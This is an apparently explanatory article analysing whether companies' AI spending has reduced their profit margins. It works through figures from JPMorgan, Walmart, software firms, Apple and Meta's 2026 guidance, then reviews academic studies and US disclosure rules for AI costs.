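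JPMorgan's technology budget for 2025 was about $18 billion, equal to 10% of its 2024 revenue. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that the bank was spending about $2 billion a year on AI and already saving about as much. If he is right, AI had little or no net effect on the bank's efficiency ratio (expenses as a share of revenue), which would have been about 1.1 percentage points higher without the savings.

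Either possibility would be hard to see in the accounts. JPMorgan's ratio improved by more than three points in 2024, but a $7.9 billion gain on Visa shares accounted for more than two of those points. Profit forecasts also change a lot. Between June 30 and September 4, 2026, analysts raised their estimate of the bank's third-quarter earnings per share from $5.49 to $5.84, according to Butters. With about 2.7 billion shares, the increase amounts to over $900 million of profit, more than twice the after-tax cost of a quarter's AI spending at Dimon's figure.

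Bank of America's figure is larger but less precise. The bank planned to spend $4 billion of its $13 billion technology budget for 2025 on new initiatives, including AI, so $4 billion is the upper limit on what it planned to spend on new AI projects. Banks have also spent heavily on new technology for decades, so some AI spending probably replaces spending on older projects and doesn't raise total costs.

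Changes in interest rates, insurance claims and loan losses are likelier explanations than AI for most of the expected 0.7-point fall in net margins across the financial sector, even though banks spend heavily on technology. The fall is roughly 0.9 points before tax. For AI to explain all of it, banks and insurers would have had to add almost as much AI spending in one year, relative to revenue, as JPMorgan's entire program, and get nothing back.

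Walmart does not publish an AI budget, so the table shows the cost of a $30 monthly subscription for every one of its 2.1 million employees, including those who stock shelves. Even this implausibly large purchase would cost only 0.1% of revenue. That is nearly as much as Walmart's margin improved in the year to January 2025, so a careful retailer would notice the expense, but an outsider would have trouble separating it from other changes in profit. For comparison, analysts cut their forecast of Walmart's third-quarter earnings per share from $0.68 to $0.64 over the summer of 2026, which is about $320 million of profit in one quarter.

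Accenture, the consulting and outsourcing company, said in 2023 that it would invest $3 billion in data and AI over three years. Part of that was for acquisitions, which, unlike pay, do not immediately reduce operating income. The program equaled about 1.5% of revenue a year, yet the adjusted margin rose by 0.1 percentage points. Accenture aims for small, steady margin gains, so it probably restrained other costs to fund the investment. Because a stable margin at such a company is partly a management target, it is weak evidence that AI costs little.

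Consulting and outsourcing companies also risk losing revenue, even if they spend nothing on AI, because clients may use AI to do work that they used to pay for. For the third quarter, analysts expected revenue at S&P 500 companies in IT services, Accenture's industry, to grow by 3% and profits by 5%, which would mean slow growth but no squeeze on margins.

### Software companies

Supplying software to one more customer used to cost almost nothing, which is why software companies often have gross margins of 70% or 80%. An AI feature costs money each time someone uses it, because the company, or the cloud service it rents from, has to run a model.

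Suppose a company charges $50 a month for a program that costs $10 a month to host and support, a gross margin of 80%. It adds an AI assistant at no extra charge, and each request costs two cents in computing. A customer who makes 200 requests a month adds $4 of cost and lowers the gross margin to 72%. A customer who makes 2,000 adds $40, which leaves no gross profit. Heavy users, who are the best customers for ordinary software, can therefore be the worst when the price is flat and the model is expensive to run.

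The decline in Microsoft's cloud gross margin shows the effect on a large scale, although Microsoft also owns data centers. Industry forecasts also implied lower margins at software companies. Butters reported forecasts that software revenue would grow by 18% in the third quarter and software profits by 13%. If both forecasts were right, a typical net margin of 25% would have fallen to about 24%. Analysts expected margins to rise at chip companies, with revenue growing by 80% and profits by 125%.

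The software figure could have other causes, such as higher interest costs and the depreciation of data centers at Microsoft and Oracle, which are in the same industry group. It supports the view that AI is squeezing software margins, but it doesn't prove that this is happening at smaller companies that rent their computing.

Software companies can protect their margins by charging customers according to how much they use AI. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation. In 2025 it added an option to pay 10 cents for each action an agent takes. Microsoft's GitHub limited the number of requests to advanced models included in a subscription to its programming assistant and began charging 4 cents for each additional request.

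In the example above, charging four cents per request would raise the heavy user's bill from $50 to $130. The company's cost would still be $50, so its gross margin would be 62%, lower than the original 80%, but its gross profit would be $80 instead of $40. A software company's gross margin can therefore fall while its business becomes healthier.

Usage pricing also moves the risk of heavy use to the buyer. A bank or retailer can predict its bill under a flat subscription, but when it pays per action, the bill rises with every task its employees hand to an agent. If more suppliers switch to usage pricing, the heavy-use cases in the previous calculation will become more common among companies that now spend very little.

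### What surveys of companies add

Surveys of managers can reveal effects that are not visible in company accounts. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The answers are managers' own unaudited estimates, and a company that reports a tiny effect counts the same as one that reports a large one. McKinsey sells advice about AI, and managers who championed a project have reason to credit it with some effect. These biases should push the figure up, so it is striking that it is still only 37%.

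The result could mean that AI is too small to see at most companies, or that its costs and savings are both substantial and roughly cancel out, as Dimon described at JPMorgan. A question about the net effect on profit cannot distinguish between these cases.

A quarter of US businesses used AI late in 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was more than 60%. The Bureau's regular survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, but most American businesses are small, so the average is a poor guide to the large companies in the S&P 500, where AI use is probably much more common. The survey also doesn't measure spending. It counts both a shop whose owner drafts advertisements with a free chatbot and a bank with a $2 billion AI program as users.

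Still, three-quarters of businesses reported no AI use. These businesses are not giving up profit to fund AI, apart from any they unknowingly buy as features of other software.

### When other companies' AI spending raises costs

The AI boom can reduce a company's margins even if the company doesn't have much of an AI program. Apple, for example, reported record revenue for the July–September quarter of 2026 but warned that higher AI-related costs would reduce its margins, according to AFP's *Apple beats sales and profit expectations* (2026).

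"Costs related to AI" could mean Apple's own AI projects or the higher price of components that AI data centers also need. Component prices better explain a noticeable fall in margins, because memory chips go into every iPhone, iPad and Mac, while Apple's AI contract with Google and its capital expenditure are small relative to its sales.

Higher memory prices can have a large effect on margins. Suppose a phone sells for $1,000 and costs $550 to make, including $50 of memory, so its gross margin is 45%. If the price of memory doubles, the margin falls to 40%. Raising the phone's price by $50 restores the old dollar profit per phone, but the margin is only 42.9%. To get back to 45%, the company would have to charge $1,091, and it might lose customers.

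Much of what device makers lose goes to memory makers. Micron's quarterly profit was more than ten times that of a year earlier, as 정 reported, though most of that came from demand for AI servers rather than phones. Expensive components do not hurt every buyer equally. Companies that build AI servers can often pass on higher component costs because their customers are desperate for capacity. Over the summer, analysts raised their forecasts of third-quarter earnings per share for two server makers that buy a lot of memory, from $4.21 to $6.39 for Dell and from $0.66 to $1.04 for Super Micro Computer.

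Where a cost appears in the accounts helps to separate the effect of memory prices on margins from that of AI spending. More expensive memory raises the direct cost of each device and lowers gross margin, while an AI research program mostly raises research spending, which is deducted after gross profit is calculated. If phone makers with small AI programs lose as much gross margin as those with large ones, component prices are the more likely cause. Software companies need a different comparison, because the cost of running models for customers also lowers gross margin.

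Oil prices also make it hard to see how AI spending affected the margins of airlines, chemical companies or retailers in 2026. Energy companies' expected quarterly profits rose by about $27 billion from a year earlier, equal to 0.6% of the revenue of all the S&P 500 companies outside energy and technology. Drivers and foreign buyers paid some of that increase, but fuel alone could have reduced some of these companies' margins by more than their AI subscriptions did.

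## What financial reports can show about management's intent

"Cutting margins to fund AI" implies that managers expected a lower margin and chose it anyway. Financial reports can show fairly well what managers expected. Meta's forecasts in January 2026 implied that its margin would fall unless revenue grew by at least 38%, so its managers cannot have been surprised when it fell. Showing what a company gave up is much harder, because nobody can observe the margin it would have had without the AI spending.

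The strongest evidence that management chose a lower margin is guidance, issued before the results, that can only be met if the margin falls. The next strongest is a decision to raise capital expenditure after disappointing profits, since a company that cared most about its margin would hesitate to do so. Explanations of past results in the management discussion section of a 10-K are weaker. Remarks on earnings calls are usually the weakest, because managers risk little by making them. Managers lose credibility when a profit forecast is wrong, but a statement that AI is the company's top priority can hardly be proved wrong.

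### Guidance that accepts a lower margin

Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Meta had told investors it expected its costs to grow much faster in 2026.

On January 28, 2026, Meta forecast expenses of $162–169 billion for the year and operating income above the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025. It gave no full-year revenue forecast or margin target, but the expense forecast is enough to work out what it must have expected.

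To keep its 2025 margin of 41.4%, Meta could spend only 58.6% of its revenue. Revenue would have to grow by 38%, to $277 billion, if expenses were $162 billion, and by 44% if they were $169 billion. It had grown by 22% in 2025.

Keeping the profit promise was much easier. Meta needed revenue of $245–252 billion, or growth of 22–26%, which would give a margin of 33–34%. It could therefore keep the promise by growing about as fast as before, even with a margin seven or eight percentage points lower.

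Meta repeated the promise in its July report, again without a margin target. Analysts then expected revenue of $253.9 billion for the year, according to S&P Global. With that revenue, Meta would need an operating margin of only 32.8% to match its 2025 operating income.

In its latest guidance, from October, Meta forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion and full-year expenses of $175–179 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026). The full-year margin also uses the revenue Meta has already reported for the first three quarters. The worst case in the table combines the lowest revenue with the highest expenses, and the best case does the reverse.

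| Meta in 2026, implied by guidance | Worst case | Midpoint | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 254.7 | 256.2 | 257.7 |
| Expenses, $ billion | 179.0 | 177.0 | 175.0 |
| Operating income, $ billion | 75.7 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Operating margin, % | 29.7 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Margin without the third-quarter legal settlement, % | 33.6 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| Margin without any of the year's legal and severance charges, % | 35.0 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

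The midpoint is a margin of about 31%, down from 41% in 2025. Legal and severance charges account for half of that fall, and the other half is close to what the January forecasts implied.

Even in the best case, operating income would be slightly below 2025's, so Meta is likely to break its promise. Without the $9.89 billion settlement charge, operating income would have exceeded 2025's by $2–9 billion, so the likely miss is poor evidence about AI spending. Meta had warned in its July release that trials over harm to young people might cause a material loss.

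Meta's margin this year could still end up lower. On the day of the October report, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and Meta plans to appeal, Gerut reported. Meta's guidance implies fourth-quarter expenses of $48–52 billion, which is too low to include such a charge. If Meta had to record all of it this year, the margin would be about 21%. Companies record a legal loss once it is probable and they can estimate it, so an appeal could delay or remove the charge.

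Guidance shows what managers expect, but they may expect a lower margin because of things they did not choose, such as higher wages or component prices. Meta's guidance is stronger evidence of intent because the company named AI infrastructure and technical staff as the main causes of its rising expenses, and it could have built and hired less. Companies also tend to set forecasts they are confident of beating, so Meta's managers may privately have hoped for a somewhat better margin, though they are very unlikely to have hoped for 38% growth.

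### Raising capital plans after profits disappoint

Meta raised its 2026 capital expenditure guidance three times. It made the first increase in April, just after reporting first-quarter operating income of $22.9 billion (Meta, 2026).

| Date of guidance | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Operating income in the quarter just reported, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January | 115–135 | +6% |
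| April | 125–145 | +30% |
| July | 130–145 | −8% |
| October | 135–145 | −37% |

Meta's increases to its spending forecast don't clearly match a decline in its profits. The largest increase came after the best quarter, and Meta attributed most of it to component prices. In July and October, Meta raised only the bottom of the forecast range. Companies often narrow a forecast as they learn more during the year, so those two increases are weak evidence that Meta had become more willing to give up profit.

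AI was not the reason Meta's profits missed forecasts either. *Meta shares drop as Q2 profit declines* (Ortutay, 2026) reports second-quarter earnings of $6.18 a share, below the $7.19 analysts had expected. At Meta's 16% tax rate for the quarter, the legal and severance charges cost about $1.17 a share. Without them, earnings would have been about $7.35, which is above the forecast unless analysts had already allowed for some of the charges. The third-quarter miss was much larger, with profit almost 50% below expectations according to The Straits Times, but the settlement explains most of it.

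Meta's October range implies capital expenditure of $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter, since the company spent about $86 billion in the first nine months. That would be at least 40% more than in the third quarter. Some of it is probably spending delayed from the third quarter, when capital expenditure was $35 billion and investors had expected $41 billion. Still, Meta did not lower its forecast after a quarter of negative free cash flow, though it could easily have done so.

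### How Meta's margin fell and recovered in 2022 and 2023

Meta has had a similar fall before, and that time it did raise its spending plans after a bad quarter. The figures in the next table come from its 10-Ks, and capital expenditure includes principal payments on finance leases.

| Meta | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 117.9 | 116.6 | 134.9 | 164.5 |
| Costs and expenses, $ billion | 71.2 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
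| Operating margin, % | 39.6 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 19.2 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Employees at year-end | 71,970 | 86,482 | 67,317 | 74,067 |

In October 2022 Meta reported that its quarterly operating income had fallen by 46%. It also forecast that in 2023 its expenses would rise to $96–101 billion and its capital expenditure to $34–39 billion. It expected AI capacity to account for nearly all of the growth in capital expenditure. If revenue had stayed flat, these expenses would have cut the operating margin to between 13% and 18%. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter the next day. The forecast was much clearer evidence that management had chosen to accept lower margins than anything Meta did in 2026.

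Meta then announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023, and it repeatedly lowered its spending forecasts. Its 2023 expenses were $88.2 billion, nearly $8 billion below the bottom of the original range. Guidance is therefore good evidence of what managers intend when they issue it, but they can abandon the plan within weeks.

The job cuts kept total expenses nearly flat, with only a slight rise from 2022 to 2023. Revenue grew by 16% over the same period, and that growth restored the margin. Depreciation kept rising.

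It is also doubtful that Meta's managers chose the whole fall in its margin in 2022. They chose to increase expenses by 23% that year, which Meta could have afforded if revenue had grown as it had in earlier years. With revenue growth of 20%, its margin would have been 38%. Instead revenue fell by 1%, partly because changes to Apple's privacy rules had made ads less effective and advertisers were cutting back.

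Revenue has grown quickly in 2026, so the lower margin is much closer to what Meta planned. But a recovery like 2023's would be harder. Capital expenditure will be about 55% of revenue in 2026, up from 27% in 2022, and the depreciation on that equipment will continue even if Meta stops buying more.

Shareholders could not force Meta to cut its spending, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. They can only sell their shares, as many did in 2022.

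### Explanations in filings and on calls

The SEC requires the management discussion in a 10-K to explain material changes in revenue and expenses, and to describe known trends reasonably likely to affect income. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report. This section is not audited, but auditors read it for conflicts with the financial statements.

These explanations reliably identify which costs rose but are usually vague about how much each contributed. In its latest quarterly filing, Meta attributed the rise in its expenses mainly to legal costs, infrastructure, cloud services from other companies and AI tokens, EconoTimes reported. Meta gave an exact figure for the legal settlement, but readers cannot tell from such a list how much AI spending reduced its margin.

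Meta has been more precise about Reality Labs. In its 10-K for 2022, it told investors that its investments in the division had reduced that year's operating profit by about $13.7 billion. This clearly discloses a deliberate sacrifice of profit, although the figure slightly overstates how much was deliberate, since some of the loss came from headsets that sold poorly. Meta could give the figure because Reality Labs is a separate segment with its own revenue and costs. There is no equivalent figure for AI because it is part of nearly everything Meta does.

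Meta's closest equivalent for AI is its statement that it expects newer AI projects to take longer to produce returns than investment in its core business, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026). A company that spends now and expects returns later is accepting lower profit in the meantime, at least on those projects.

Executives can be more candid on earnings calls than in filings because analysts ask follow-up questions. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting" (Bloomberg, *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors*, 2025). He evidently worried more about spending too little than too much. But an executive can sincerely hold that view and still expect the company's margin to rise, as Alphabet's finance chief did in March. The remark is useful mainly because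 Meta's forecasts support it.

US law also gives companies considerable protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they label the forecasts as such and include meaningful warnings. This covers both guidance and predictions made on earnings calls, so neither is as binding as a promise.

### The missing comparison

Even if a report shows beyond doubt that managers expected the margin to fall and went ahead with the AI spending, it doesn't show how much that spending reduced the margin. That requires a comparison with the margin the company would have had in the same year without the spending. The previous year's margin can be a poor substitute for that figure.

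Two hypothetical companies each had revenue of $100 billion and a margin of 30% last year. Each spends an extra $5 billion on AI this year and records all of it as an expense. Company A's ordinary business is booming, and AI adds $2 billion of revenue. Company B is in a recession, and AI adds $8 billion.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin last year | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| This year without AI: revenue, $ billion | 110 | 95 |
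| This year without AI: expenses, $ billion | 72 | 73 |
| This year without AI: margin | 34.5% | 23.2% |
| This year with AI: revenue, $ billion | 112 | 103 |
| This year with AI: expenses, $ billion | 77 | 78 |
| This year with AI: margin | 31.3% | 24.3% |

Company A reports a higher margin than last year, even though AI reduced its operating income by $3 billion. Company B's margin fell by almost six points, although AI added $3 billion to its operating income. Someone who saw only the reported margins would conclude that B was sacrificing profit for AI and A was not. Outsiders never see what the companies' results would have been without AI, and managers can only estimate them.

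The same problem makes it hard to say what Meta gave up in 2026. Its expenses will be about $163.5 billion at the midpoint of its guidance, excluding the legal and severance charges. If they would have grown by 10% without additional AI spending, to $129.5 billion, then that spending is $34 billion. It pays for itself this year if it brings in $34 billion of revenue. In that case, Meta's revenue would have grown by about 10.5% without it, instead of 27%.

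So Meta gave up current profit for AI only if it would have grown by more than 10.5% without the AI spending. Meta credits AI with better recommendations and more effective ads, so some of its growth certainly came from AI, but it has not published an estimate of how much for the whole company. Its revenue grew by 16% in 2023 and 22% in each of the next two years. That suggests it did give up profit, though AI was already improving its ads in those years.

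At the break-even point in this example, Meta's operating income would have been the same with or without the added AI spending, but its margin would have been 36.2% with the spending and 41.7% without it. This is a good argument for Meta's preference for measuring profit in dollars rather than as a margin, although a company that looks only at dollars can justify a lot of spending that barely pays for itself.

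A few comparisons can narrow the possibilities. An analyst can compare a company with similar ones that spend less on AI, but companies that spend heavily usually differ in other ways too. The best evidence comes from tests in which Meta withholds a new AI model from some users and measures the difference in ad sales. But these tests rarely account for the cost of developing the model, and Meta chooses which results to publish.

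### Studies of filings and hiring

Researchers have tried to solve the comparison problem by studying many companies at once. Few companies publish their AI spending, so researchers estimate it from the words in annual reports or from the people a company hires.

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists US public companies employed between 2010 and 2018. Companies that increased their share of AI workers by one standard deviation more than others had about 20% more sales growth and about 18% more employment growth over the eight years. To check that success was not simply leading companies to hire AI workers, the researchers also used companies' existing ties to universities strong in AI, which made such workers easier to recruit.

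Sales and employment grew by similar amounts, with no clear gain in sales per worker. This is more consistent with AI making companies bigger than with AI changing their margins. But the data end before generative AI, when the main cost of AI was a small number of specialists and a company could not have spent half its revenue on data centers.

In *Artificial intelligence focus and firm performance*, Mishra, Ewing and Cooper (2022) searched the 10-Ks of US-listed companies for AI-related language and compared it with financial results. Companies that focused more on AI had higher net profitability and used their resources more efficiently. If the focus on AI caused the higher profitability, AI spending was not reducing margins before the present boom. But profitability may instead explain the focus on AI, since profitable companies have more money to try new technology and more reason to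 boast about it. Word counts also cannot distinguish a large program from a small one that the company describes at length.

A company can also become more efficient without keeping the benefit. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest US audit firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in recent AI investment was associated with 5% fewer restatements of clients' accounts, 0.9% lower audit fees and, after four years, 7.1% fewer accounting employees. Clients received part of the gain through lower fees. Most audit firms are partnerships that don't publish full accounts, so the study cannot show what happened to their margins. Auditing may also not be typical of other industries.

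The best support for the idea that companies sacrifice margins temporarily comes from US Census data on manufacturers. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues (2025) found that productivity tended to fall at first when companies adopted AI, especially at older companies, and that early adopters later grew faster. They measured productivity rather than margins, and factories that use AI to inspect parts or predict breakdowns are very different from Meta. But a pattern of early losses and later gains would help explain why studies that average over many years find little harm to profits.

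None of the four studies covers the period when the largest spenders doubled their capital expenditure. The studies are more relevant to companies that buy AI than to companies that build data centers for it.

### Why mentions of AI exaggerate spending

Companies can mention AI without investing in it. FactSet counted about 300 companies in the S&P 500 that mentioned it on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025, but a handful of companies accounted for most of the capital expenditure. Many of the mentions in a 10-K are in the list of risks, where a company may warn that competitors could use AI or that criminals could use it for fraud. A researcher who counts mentions of AI to measure investment would need to exclude these warnings.

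Companies also relabel old work as AI. A bank that has used statistical models to detect card fraud for 20 years can accurately call them AI, and its AI program then appears to grow without any new spending. Analysts often bring up AI on earnings calls, so the number of mentions partly measures their interest.

Companies' claims about their AI are sometimes false. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. According to the SEC, human workers had to step in for the vast majority of orders, and for a time another company supplied the speech technology that Presto presented as its own. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

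Presto made false claims about what its product could do. A false claim about spending would be harder to detect, because a company that announces "a major investment in AI" without stating an amount gives regulators almost nothing to test. Still, the case shows that a company can greatly exaggerate its AI's abilities even in official filings.

Mentions of AI can also understate how much a company uses it. Meta's systems for choosing ads used AI long before investors asked about it, and a retailer may pay for AI features inside ordinary software without mentioning them. Purchase commitments, job advertisements for AI engineers and rising research costs are better evidence than mentions, because a company has to pay for them.

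### What companies must disclose about AI costs

US accounting rules do not require companies to report AI spending separately. Companies usually group expenses by purpose, such as research or marketing, and AI spending can fall into any of those groups. They must report total research and development expense but need not break it down by project.

Segment reporting rules help only if a company manages AI separately. Since their 2024 annual reports, companies have had to disclose each segment's significant expenses if these are regularly reported to the chief executive or whoever else allocates resources. If those internal reports don't list AI as a cost, the published ones don't have to either. Alphabet reveals more than most companies by reporting shared AI development outside its main segments, though it combines those costs with others.

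In the management discussion, the SEC requires a company to describe its material cash requirements, including capital expenditure, along with their general purpose and the expected source of the money. A company can satisfy this rule with a sentence saying that it expects to pay for data centers from operating cash flow and borrowing. The rule concerns cash, so the company doesn't have to estimate how the spending will affect its margin.

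The next improvement will come from a new rule that makes public companies disclose how much of each relevant expense line is pay. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, issued it in November 2024 as Accounting Standards Update 2024-03. Companies must also show in a table how much of each line is depreciation, amortization of intangible assets and inventory purchases, and describe the remainder in words.

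The rule applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will therefore publish their first annual breakdowns in early 2028. Oracle and Microsoft, whose financial years begin in June and July, will follow in mid-2028. Quarterly breakdowns become mandatory a year after the annual ones. Companies may choose to apply the rule only to new periods, so some readers will have to wait until 2029 to compare two full years.

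Meta's research and development expense rose by $8.7 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but outsiders could only estimate how much of the increase was pay and how much was depreciation. A breakdown with both figures would let readers see whether the margin was falling because of current hiring or because of equipment that Meta had bought earlier.

Rented computing, AI tokens and electricity will still be included in the remaining expenses, which can be large and which companies don't have to break down in dollars. If a company buys AI rather than building it, most of its AI spending will be in that total and won't be shown separately. The pay figure will combine AI researchers with other engineers, and the depreciation figure will combine servers that train models with those that store photographs.
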